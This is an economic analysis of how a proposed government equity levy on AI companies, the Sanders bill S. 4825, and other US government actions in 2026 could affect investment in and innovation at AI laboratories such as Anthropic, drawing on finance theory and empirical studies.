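Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. It plans around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Outside capital makes large orders safe because it can cover a shortfall in revenue. If that capital became more expensive, a cautious company would order less capacity, and the effect on its research would appear only years later, when the additional data centers would have opened.

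### Expropriation risk

Expropriation risk is the chance that a government takes part of an investment's value without full payment. Suppose investors would accept a return of 10% a year from an AI company if they saw no such risk. They then come to believe that each year there is a probability *p* that the government will take a fraction *q* of the company's value. Their expected loss is *p* × *q* a year, and they will demand roughly that much extra return. With a 5% chance of losing 50%, the extra return is 2.5 percentage points, for a total of 12.5%. (It is 2.8 points if the government takes half of the year's profit as well as half of the original investment.)

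When investors demand a higher return, a company's value can fall greatly. An asset that pays $10 billion a year forever is worth $100 billion to investors who demand 10% and $80 billion to investors who demand 12.5%. If the payments grow by 7% a year, the asset is worth $333 billion at 10% and only $182 billion at 12.5%, a fall of 45%. People who buy shares in an AI laboratory are paying mostly for profits in the distant future, so the same fear of a government stake would reduce a laboratory's value by a larger percentage than an electric utility's.

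OpenAI's reported offer to give the government a 5% stake would have a much smaller effect. At the same 5% yearly chance, investors would require an extra return of a quarter of a percentage point. Even that may overstate the effect, because shareholders who agree to a gift have not been expropriated, and later investors have no reason to worry unless they expect the government to seek more.

For the Sanders bill, *q* is large but *p* is probably small, because the bill is unlikely to pass. A 1% yearly chance of losing half would add half a percentage point to the return investors require. Nobody can observe *p* directly, and company documents reveal little about it. Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). But a prospectus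 is supposed to list everything that might go wrong, and this warning is about regulation of a company with unpopular views on safety, which could happen without any government stake.

The fraction *q* can also differ from the size of the stake. If the government pays a fair price, *q* is zero however many shares it buys. If its control makes the whole company less valuable, *q* is larger than the stake. For example, if the government takes half of a company and its value then falls by 20%, the private owners keep 40% of the original value, so *q* is 60%. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* makes this point about Sanders's estimate of a $7 trillion fund, which uses current valuations that the bill would probably depress.

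### What the matching rule does to new projects

Passing S. 4825 would end investors' uncertainty about whether the government would take half, but the bill would still affect investment because the fund would get a free share for every new share a company issued. The figures that follow are calculated from the bill's wording and are not an official estimate.

Suppose the fund holds half of a company worth $900 billion, and private owners hold the other $450 billion. The company sells $100 billion of new shares to pay for a data center that is worth exactly what it cost. An ordinary company's existing owners would neither gain nor lose. Here, the fund still owns half after the sale, so its stake is worth $500 billion of the company's new $1,000 billion value. The new investors hold shares worth the $100 billion they paid, since they would not have bought them otherwise. That leaves $400 billion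 for the original private owners, who have lost $50 billion to the fund.

Let *V* be the company's value before the project, *I* the project's cost, and *B* the value it adds. Private owners together hold half the company, which is worth *V*/2 before the project and (*V* + *B*)/2 after it. The new investors' shares are worth *I*, so the original private owners are left with (*V* + *B*)/2 − *I*. This exceeds *V*/2 only if *B* is greater than 2*I*, so a project paid for with new shares must add more than twice its cost before the original private owners benefit.

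If the company borrows the money instead, the rule doesn't apply. The U.S. Senate text defines equity interests as stock or, in a partnership, a claim on capital or profits, and a loan is neither. If the company borrows *I* for a project that adds *B* to its value, its shares gain *B* − *I* in value, and the private owners get half of that gain. The same is true if the company spends its own retained earnings, because half of that cash already belonged to the fund. Either way, the private owners benefit from any project that adds more than it costs.

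| Value added by a $100 billion project | Private owners' gain if new shares pay for it | The fund's gain if new shares pay for it | Gain to each if debt or retained earnings pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | −$50 billion | $50 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | −$25 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion |
| $200 billion | 0 | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| $250 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion | $75 billion |

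The problem comes from the free matching shares, not the size of the government's stake. If the fund held half of the company but got no new shares when the company sold some, the private owners would still gain from any project worth more than it cost. With free matching shares, even a much smaller stake would cause some distortion. If the government's stake is *s*, a project that costs *I* must add at least *I* / (1 − *s*) to the company's value for the private owners not to lose money. For a 5% stake, that is 5.3% more than the project's cost. The reported terms of OpenAI's offer do not include a right to free matching shares.

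The bill sharply raises the return a project must earn to satisfy its private owners. If investors demand 10% a year, a project that pays a steady income forever must earn 20% a year, and one that pays off all at once after five years must earn about 26% a year.

The fund has the opposite incentive because it contributes nothing to a share sale but receives half of whatever value the project adds. It would gain even from a data center that cost $100 billion and was worth $40 billion. Commissioners who cared only about the fund's value would approve wasteful projects, and private owners would reject good ones. Each side would have half the votes, so neither could outvote the other.

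It is also unclear who would represent the private owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of shares that lets a trust elect most of the board, and a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Neither carries a claim on profits. Read literally, the bill's class-by-class rule would give the Treasury a second founders' share and as many shares of the trust's class as the trust holds.

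A company can avoid the matching rule only to the extent that it can fund itself from loans or profits. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, and at that rate the company would need eight years to earn as much as it raised in the November share sale. Lenders might provide more, but they want either a steady income or collateral that keeps its value, and AI chips lose theirs within a few years. Convertible notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares, would only postpone the problem, because the company would issue new shares when investors made the exchange.

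The rule would therefore burden a young laboratory that is growing faster than its income more than a company like Nvidia, which can pay for its expansion out of profits. The burden would be greatest in a slump, when a laboratory whose revenue had fallen short would still owe payments for its computing, lenders would be wary, and selling shares might be the only way to survive. The bill's separation clause would also exclude some of the most likely buyers, companies in other lines of business. Anthropic, for example, said in its filing that the owners of its non-voting shares are "primarily strategic business partners".

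Paying an engineer $1 million in cash would cost the private owners $500,000, because the fund would bear the other half. Paying the same engineer in shares would cost them the full $1 million, because the fund would get matching shares of equal value. A company could respond with bonuses that track the share price but are paid in cash, which seem to fall outside the bill's wording. This would suit a company with plenty of cash better than a young one, which offers shares because it can't match the salaries at Google.

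The tax applies in full as soon as a company's yearly receipts from AI exceed $200 million. Investors might value a start-up with receipts of $199 million at 20 times its receipts, or about $4 billion. If one more large customer pushed it over the threshold, its owners would lose about $2 billion. At the same multiple, receipts would have to reach about $400 million a year for the owners to recover that loss. A company that expected its receipts to level off at $300 million would do better to stay under the threshold by turning customers away or raising its prices until enough of them left.

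Splitting the company in two would not help if the same people controlled both parts, because the bill counts their receipts together. Selling it for cash to a larger covered company might help. The buyer would issue no new shares, so it would owe no tax on the purchase, and the founders would be paid in full. The bill lists fair competition among its goals, but it could push promising start-ups to sell to the largest companies.

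The threshold would also affect investors in much younger companies. Venture capital funds expect most start-ups to fail and earn their profits from the few that grow very large, which are the ones that would cross the threshold. Critics of the bill have concentrated on political interference in companies. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* works through the doubling of the share count but argues that government stakes would "poison the well of innovation" because officials would pick winners and losers. The dilution from issuing matching shares is a stronger objection, because it would happen even if the commissioners were wise and left the managers alone.

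### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about a government stake can delay investment even when the investment would be profitable on average. If a company can't recover the money it spends on a project and will soon learn whether the project is worthwhile, it may do better to wait. Ben Bernanke made this argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

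Suppose investors buy shares to fund a data center that costs $100 billion. It will be worth $130 billion to them if Congress leaves ownership alone. If Congress passes a law like S. 4825 next year, they will keep half of that, or $65 billion. They put the chance of such a law passing at 20%.

- If they invest now, the expected value is 0.8 × $130 billion + 0.2 × $65 billion = $117 billion, for a profit of $17 billion.
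- If they wait a year, they invest only if the law fails, and then make $30 billion. That is worth $27.3 billion today at a 10% discount rate, and multiplying by the 80% chance gives $21.8 billion.

Waiting saves the investors from a 20% chance of losing $35 billion, an expected loss of $7 billion, and costs them $2.2 billion in delayed profit. Waiting is therefore better by $4.8 billion, so they hold back from a project that they expect to be profitable. Apart from the cost of delay, their decision depends only on the size of the possible loss, which Bernanke called the "bad news principle". A larger profit if the law fails gives the investors little reason to invest sooner, because they can still earn it next year.

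This example leaves out competition. If a rival builds first, the data center may be worth less than $130 billion a year later. Waiting stops being worthwhile once a year's delay reduces the project's value by more than about 5%, to below $123.4 billion. A delay could easily do that in an industry where the record for the largest data center doubles every seven months. Amodei has warned that a shortage of capacity could send Anthropic's customers to competitors. Waiting is therefore probably worth little to a frontier laboratory, and more to suppliers such as power companies and chipmakers, whose projects take longer to build and who have fewer close rivals.

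Economic theory doesn't settle whether uncertainty raises or lowers research spending either. Keum (2020) summarizes two arguments against Bernanke's. Research can be seen as buying an option on future growth, which becomes more valuable as the future becomes less certain, because the company can exploit a good result and drop a bad one. Short-term uncertainty may also make little difference to a project that takes many years to build and pay off.

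### Evidence from elections and patents

*What Affects Innovation More* (Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) is the largest test of the question, covering 43 countries from 1976 to 2010. It uses national elections as a sign of policy uncertainty, comparing periods when voters might soon change the government with other times, and measures innovation with US patent data. It also records whether the government was on the left, in the center or on the right, to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of policy itself. It compares each industry in each country with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between, say, German carmakers and Brazilian ones.

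Nearly every measure of innovation fell significantly in the year after an election. The fall was larger for patents that later inventors cited heavily, for exploratory work, and for industries that depend most on innovation. Fewer inventors filed patents, and spending on research and development fell. Most of the measures did not differ by which side governed.

A weak economy could both unsettle politics and reduce innovation, so Bhattacharya and colleagues looked separately at close presidential elections, whose dates are fixed in advance and whose results are hard to predict. They found the same pattern. They also found a stronger effect in ethnically divided countries, where elections tend to cause more disruption.

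Elections are a fairly mild source of uncertainty. Baker, Baksy and colleagues found in *Elections, Political Polarization, and Economic Uncertainty* that an index of economic policy uncertainty in 23 countries averaged 13% higher in the month of a national election and the month before than in the rest of the cycle. In the United States, it rose by 28% in the month of a close and polarized presidential election, compared with elections that were neither. If such modest, routine swings can reduce patenting, an active proposal to take half of an industry might well reduce it more.

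*Does Political Uncertainty Lead To More Innovation?* describes research from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that found the opposite for American companies, which tended to spend more on research and development when political uncertainty was high, particularly around close elections for governor. The results may differ because a governor has less power over a company than a national government does, so an uncertain race could make flexibility valuable without threatening the whole investment, but this is a guess.

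Bhattacharya and colleagues' findings may not fully apply to AI. Frontier laboratories protect much of their work through secrecy, so a drop in patents would be a poor measure of a drop in their progress. The finding that policy doesn't matter applies even less well, because it comes from comparing ordinary governments of the left and right in countries where both sides win elections, and few of those governments tried to take half of a company's shares. S. 4825's matching rule would discourage share-funded projects for as long as the law was in force, so the harm would continue even after the bill had passed and the uncertainty was over.

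### What investors charge when a state is already an owner

In *Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (2015), Ginka Borisova, Veljko Fotak, Kateryna Holland and William Megginson examined the extra interest that listed companies in 43 countries paid on their bonds between 1991 and 2010. Companies with a government shareholder generally paid more than other companies in normal times, but they paid less during financial crises.

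Lenders probably weigh two possible effects of having the government as a shareholder. The government may push the company into politically useful but unprofitable projects, which makes default more likely. It may also rescue the company, but that matters most when default is near. During a boom, when default is unlikely, an AI laboratory would therefore probably pay somewhat more to borrow, which makes debt a less attractive way around the matching rule. S. 4825 would also make a rescue less likely because it forbids the fund to rescue a failing company, though Congress could still do so with other money.

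Share prices show a similar pattern. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared about a thousand purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign wealth funds with several thousand by private financial investors. The company's share price rose when a sovereign fund bought in, but by less than when a comparable private investor did. This gap was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. In the three years after a sovereign fund invested, the company's return on assets and sales growth declined.

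These results favor a small passive fund over the Sanders commission, which would have board seats. But they don't show that a passive fund benefits a company that gets nothing in return for its shares. Sovereign funds normally pay for their shares and often choose companies they expect to do well, so the rise in price may reflect the money or the endorsement. A donated stake brings no money, and it wouldn't be an endorsement if every AI company gave one. If states tend to buy companies with worse prospects, that could also explain some of the discount. The discount remained after Bortolotti and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the companies and the deals, but they couldn't adjust for everything a buyer knows.

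### A levy that happens only once

Defenders of a large transfer have a good reply to much of this. The companies have already built their data centers and trained their models, and a tax on existing shares can't undo that work. If the government takes half of the shares once, and everyone believes it will never do so again, the levy doesn't deter people from funding the next project. As the calculation above shows, private owners still have a reason to accept every project worth more than its cost if the government owns half the company but gets no free shares later. On this argument, a one-time levy could raise trillions without discouraging investment, which almost no other tax can do.

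Sanders called his plan a "one-time, 50-percent tax" in a June 1 speech, which Leddy quotes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. But the bill he introduced contains an "additional tax" on every later issue of shares. It would also charge the initial tax to each new company that crossed the threshold, so a start-up founded in 2030 could still face it.

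The matching rule keeps the fund's half from shrinking with every share sale, and stops a company from diluting the fund on purpose by selling shares cheaply to insiders. A less damaging way to do this would be to give the fund the right, which many shareholders have, to buy enough of any new issue to keep its percentage, at the same price as everyone else. If the fund had paid for half of the $100 billion issue in the earlier example, it would have ended up with the same $500 billion, and the original private owners would have kept their $450 billion. But the public would have had to pay $50 billion. For a share sale the size of Anthropic's in November, the fund's half would have cost about $41 billion.

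Even a levy without a matching rule discourages investment if investors expect it. The asset in the earlier example, which pays $10 billion a year, is worth $100 billion when investors see no risk. A 5% yearly chance of losing half of it, repeated forever, reduces its value to $80 billion. If investors are certain that the government can impose the levy only once, the value is $83.3 billion, hardly better. The one-time limit reassures investors only after the levy has happened. A law could protect new investment in the meantime by exempting shares issued after the date of the proposal, but S. 4825 takes half of all shares outstanding on the day the tax falls due, which would affect anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November.

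The US government can't easily bind itself to stop at one levy, because each Congress can repeal what the last one enacted. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, describes the general problem and uses patents as one example. A government does best to promise an inventor a monopoly, then break the promise once the invention exists so that everyone can use it. Inventors can foresee this, so the promise works only if something stops the government from breaking it. Similarly, a first levy that raised $7 trillion and did no visible harm would be a strong argument for a second.

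The history of capital levies, which are one-time taxes on wealth, gives some support to the worry that investors will act before the government takes a stake. Barry Eichengreen reviewed past levies in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1990) and found that most had failed, often because a long public debate gave owners time to move their wealth out of reach. The main success was in Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying power limited democratic politics. American AI companies could not move abroad so easily under the bill's rules, but investors could put new money into other things.

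Several things would make a promise to take a stake only once more believable. Courts might require compensation for any further taking. The fund would own half of the industry, so a second levy that frightened investors would reduce the value of its own shares and the payments voters expected from it. The bill's justification is that AI companies owe the public a share because they built their models from humanity's collective writing and art. Investors in drug companies could therefore regard the levy as specific to AI, but that would not reassure investors in the next AI company.

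Familiar public wealth funds, such as those in Norway and Alaska, are less reassuring than they seem because they do not show how investors behave after a government has taken shares from existing owners and promised to stop. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in comments that Leddy reports that these two funds hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Those governments could therefore build up large funds without taking shares from existing owners.

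## How investors responded to government action against AI companies in 2026

In 2026, the US government restricted military use of Anthropic's models and ordered the company to keep its newest ones from foreigners, while the president and a senator each talked about taking shares in AI companies. Anthropic raised about $144 billion after the first of these shocks, so political risk of this kind clearly did not cut off its funding. It is much harder to tell whether the risk made that funding more expensive.

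### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then disagreed over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that Anthropic described as "historically reserved for US adversaries".

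The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors on Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than one contract. Contractors that must keep Claude out of military projects may find it simpler to drop it everywhere. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars and needed relief quickly, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*.

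The sum was plausible, although a company asking for quick relief has a reason to give a high estimate of its losses. Particle News puts Anthropic's revenue in February at roughly $14 billion a year. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, estimated in June that business customers supplied 80% of revenue. Losing a fifth of the revenue from those customers would have cost Anthropic more than $2 billion a year.

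Anthropic sued in two federal courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. On August 27 a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending when the company published its prospectus in late October.

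Investors put more money into Anthropic after the designation than before it. Weeks before the designation, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, according to the investment research firm Kalkine. In late May, with both lawsuits pending, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. It sold about 8% of the company in the first round and about 7% in the second.

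### The June export order

An order from the Trump administration led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models on June 12. According to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the order concerned the newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was a new kind of risk for anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government had shown it could shut the company down.

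The order lasted 18 days, and the immediate loss was probably small. The two models were expensive to run, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), and Anthropic had planned to include them in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. The order therefore mostly covered a period when the company was subsidizing its customers, although Anthropic would have collected usage fees for some of the 18 days under its original schedule.

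The effect on foreign customers is harder to price. Axios expected countries and companies to start looking for alternatives, and the German broadcaster DW reported calls for more data centers and chip factories in Europe. Europe had few alternatives at the time. DW quoted the economist Clemens Fuest, who put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States.

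The government's reason for singling out Anthropic was unclear, according to the legal journal Just Security, and some observers suspected a link with the Pentagon dispute. If investors think the government is punishing one company, they can move their money to its American rivals, so US laboratories as a group lose little investment. Investors could not avoid S. 4825 by moving their money to another large American AI company, because it covers all of them.

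### Share sales while Washington discussed stakes

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, the day Sanders announced his plan to take half of every large AI company. It continued with the offering after Trump's June 5 remarks about stakes, the export order, and the introduction of S. 4825 on June 18. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also went ahead with its share offering, planned for June 12, and listed that month. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

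SpaceX offers only weak evidence of how investors responded to the ownership proposals, because it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet and had planned to sell its shares before Sanders introduced his bill. OpenAI still had no public share price in mid-November, so it cannot be used to measure their response. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, counted Anthropic's offering as the second very large AI listing, after SpaceX's.

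S. 4825 had been public for five months by the time Anthropic sold its shares. In its November 10 filing, the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic priced the offering at $83 and increased it to 980 million shares. The company received about $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders who sold received the other $2 billion. Demand was clearly stronger than Anthropic and its banks had expected, although the price range may already have included a discount for political risk.

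Parekh reports that about $26 billion of the investment was to come from companies in the AI chip supply chain. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so these investors also gain as its suppliers from keeping it well funded, even if its shares do badly.

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on September 6, bettors on prediction markets saw about a 60% chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. By November 10, the top of the price range implied a value of $1.4 trillion. The appeals court ruled against Anthropic between those dates, so political risk may explain some of the drop in expectations.

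Business news is at least as good an explanation. Mowshowitz notes that revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which he blames partly on unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Prediction markets lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4% on the revenue figures, but he thinks traders already knew about the company's difficulties. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the quarter's operating loss to the cost of renting computing capacity on short contracts.

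| Date (2026) | Government action | Loss described by Anthropic | Funding or valuation before | Funding or valuation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Trump's order to agencies; supply-chain-risk designation | Possibly billions of dollars | $30 billion raised at $380 billion | $65 billion raised at about $965 billion (late May) |
| June 5 | Trump's remarks on stakes | None; no shares changed hands | Anthropic about $965 billion; OpenAI more than $850 billion | SpaceX listed later in June |
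| June 12–30 | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General risk of lost revenue | About $965 billion | 60% odds of $2 trillion or more (September 6) |
| June 18 | Introduction of S. 4825 | None; no shares changed hands | About $965 billion | 60% odds of $2 trillion or more (September 6) |
| August 27 | Court strikes down one designation | Not applicable | About $965 billion | 60% odds of $2 trillion or more (September 6) |
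| September 25 | Appeals court upholds the other designation | "Significant reputational harm" | 60% odds of $2 trillion or more | Up to $1.4 trillion (November 10 range); $1.5 trillion at the $83 price (November 18) |

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such protection would cost Anthropic money even if it kept every customer.

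Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes Anthropic's broader warning that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that such warnings are routine, particularly for government contractors. But the warnings about the Pentagon deserve more weight because they concern a dispute that was already under way.

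Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's filing covers a government takeover. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the filing's political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the filing may omit the risk that the government seizes control for much less than the company is worth. Both could be right if the filing mentions nationalization but not the discount. Porcaro notes that shareholders might sue over the price.

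Anthropic also makes a version of the critics' argument about China. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns that tighter AI regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Anthropic also says that Washington might restrict its dealings with Chinese customers and that Beijing might retaliate.

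According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' share and the trust that elects most of the board leave buyers of the ordinary shares very little control. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' profits against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. Investors still paid $83 a share. They will evidently accept directors with duties beyond profit, which S. 4825 would also require, when they trust the people who choose those directors, but they might not trust a commission appointed by the president.

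### What a rising valuation can hide

A company's valuation can rise despite political risk if its revenue grows fast enough. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Almost any company growing that fast would have attracted investors.

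Dividing the valuation by annual revenue removes some of this effect. In February investors valued Anthropic at about 27 times its revenue. In late May, when annual revenue was running at $47 billion, the multiple was 20.5, a fall of 24%. At the February multiple, Anthropic would have been worth about $1,276 billion instead of $965 billion.

Most of that fall probably had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows because some of the growth they were paying for has already happened. But political risk could account for a good part of the fall. An asset whose payments grow by 7% a year loses a quarter of its value when investors demand a return of 11% instead of 10%. The designation could therefore have added as much as a percentage point to Anthropic's cost of capital without making the funding rounds look any different.

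The ownership proposals came later, so the figures from May to November better show their effect. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The multiple did not fall during the months of Trump's remarks, S. 4825 and OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake. This is the best evidence from 2026 that talk of government stakes did little to frighten investors.

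This evidence is still rough. The $1.5 trillion includes shares that employees and others have yet to receive. The existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each, based on the count in the November 10 filing. Revenue had probably also grown since the end of September, which would put the true multiple below 22.

Anthropic's sales figures may also understate the damage. Particle News reports that demand had strained the company's computing capacity by June, and that it had rented a large data center tied to Elon Musk's operations. When a company can't serve everyone who wants its product, a customer who leaves makes room for another, and revenue barely changes. The same loss of customers would reduce revenue much more in a slump.

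Investors also had little reason to price in a transfer of half the shares, since S. 4825 was unlikely to pass. The government took no shares from AI companies in 2026, so that year's events show only how investors respond to threats and harsh treatment from a government that owns no stake in the companies. Investors could behave very differently after a law had taken half of their shares.

### What an event study would need

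Economists usually isolate the effect of news on a company's share price with an event study. They first estimate how the shares normally move with the market, using the formula *expected return* = α + β × *market return*. They then subtract the expected return on the day of the news from the actual return. The difference, called the abnormal return, is their estimate of the news's effect. This works only if the shares trade every day, the news surprises investors, and nothing else important happens to the company at the same time.

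The events of 2026 fit these conditions badly. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price on any of the dates in the table. Four events fell within 18 days in June, counting Sanders's speech on June 1. The speech also makes June 18 a poor test date, because anyone following the subject already knew from it what the bill would do.

Companies that were already listed offer a partial substitute. S. 4825 would cover Nvidia and Alphabet, so an economist could compare their abnormal returns on June 1 and 2 with those of technology companies that earn little from AI. But the effect may be too small to detect. If the speech raised the chance of a 50% transfer by two percentage points, the shares should fall by 1%, and large technology shares often move that much for no obvious reason.

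A reaction is easier to detect in a group of companies than in one because some of the random price movements cancel out. If the group's abnormal return typically varies by 1% a day, a one-day fall has to be about 2% to be distinguished from chance by the usual standard. The speech would have had to raise the bill's chances by four percentage points to cause a fall that large. Finding no reaction would therefore rule out serious alarm among investors, but they could still have been mildly alarmed.

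The prediction markets on Anthropic's valuation are another possible source, since they were active in September and responded to the revenue news in October. Prices from the hours around the appeals court's decision on September 25 would separate the effect of the ruling from that of the later slowdown, if enough people were trading. For events after November 19, researchers can use Anthropic's share price.

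## How political control affects innovation inside a company

A government stake that carries votes or vetoes can slow a laboratory's work even if it doesn't alarm investors. The stake changes who must approve a new idea, who profits from it, and who can stop it when it fails.

### Who gains from an improvement

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company, with prisons as the main example. No contract can cover every situation, and the prison's owner decides everything the contract leaves out. The paper's theory defines ownership as the power to make those decisions.

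The prison's manager can look for ways to save money that lower quality, such as hiring cheaper guards, or for ways to raise quality, such as a better method of preventing fights. A private manager who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the whole saving, and bears none of the harm. But to profit from a quality improvement, the manager has to persuade the government to pay more. Under the model's assumptions, the two sides split the gain equally.

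A manager employed by the state needs permission for both kinds of improvement and gets at most half of the gain from either. The share is often smaller because the government can hire someone else to carry out part of the manager's idea. If a fraction λ of the idea's value depends on keeping the original manager, the manager's share is λ/2.

Let β(*i*) be the value of the quality improvement from effort *i*, with both measured in dollars. Society does best if the manager adds effort until the last dollar of it adds one dollar of value, or β′(*i*) = 1. A private manager gets half the gain and so stops earlier, at β′(*i*) = 2. A public manager stops at β′(*i*) = 2/λ, which is earlier still unless λ is 1. The private manager cuts costs too much, because the harm falls on someone else, while the public manager cuts them too little.

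An example with invented numbers shows when each kind of ownership is better. Suppose effort *i* on quality is worth 2√*i*, and effort *e* on cost cutting saves 2√*e*. The figures below are net of the manager's effort and any harm to quality.

| | Private owner | State owner, λ = ½ | State owner, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from quality improvements | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gain from cost cuts that do no harm | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
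| Gain from cost cuts that destroy 80 cents of quality per dollar saved | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If cost cuts don't harm quality, private ownership produces a total gain of 1.75, about twice the 0.88 under state ownership with a partly replaceable manager (λ = ½). If they destroy 80 cents of quality per dollar saved, private ownership produces only 0.15, and state ownership does better whether the manager is partly replaceable or irreplaceable. State ownership becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds 63 cents per dollar saved with a partly replaceable manager, or 33 cents with an irreplaceable one.

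These numbers illustrate the general conditions that Hart and colleagues derive. Public ownership is clearly better when the harm from cost cutting is almost as large as the savings, and either quality improvements are unimportant or public employees have nearly as much reason to pursue them as private ones. Competition strengthens the case for private ownership. If customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a company that cuts corners has to charge less, and one that improves its product can charge more.

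That describes much of what an AI laboratory sells. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they can't easily tell whether the laboratory tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons or protected it from theft. Most of the harm from skipping those steps would fall on other people. The theory therefore supports private control over ordinary product improvements and some public say over safety and security. The government could get that say through regulation, without owning a stake, as long as it can write down in advance what it wants.

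λ is probably high at a frontier laboratory, because few people can replace its best researchers. In the model, that would keep their incentives strong even under public ownership. But the model assumes that the manager and the government are tied to each other, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes a new owner can quickly move to a competitor.

Most researchers at private laboratories also own little of the company and already need a manager's approval for expensive experiments. Government control would change who gives that approval and that person's priorities. S. 4825 would do this by giving half of the votes to a commission whose directors owe a duty to public goals. A passive 5% stake would leave the approval process unchanged, so under this theory it should have no effect on innovation.

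This analysis assumes a government that wants what is best for society. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who use public companies to give jobs or high wages to groups that support them. Such patronage makes public ownership worse than the basic model implies. Bribery, by contrast, strengthens the case for public ownership, because a politician can extract a larger bribe by selling a public asset cheaply than by appointing someone to manage it.

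### Why states finish bad projects

A soft budget constraint is the expectation that the state will rescue a failing firm or project. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea in 1979 to explain the waste he saw in socialist economies. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001), a survey of the research, explains why it is hard to believe that even a sensible government would refuse to rescue anyone.

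Suppose a slow project needs $1 million in each of two years and will then return $1.5 million. It would lose $500,000 overall, so nobody should start it. But once the first million is gone, spending another million will bring in $1.5 million, so a state bank with plenty of money will pay for the second year. People with slow projects can foresee this and apply for money, and the bank ends up funding projects it would have rejected if it had known they were slow.

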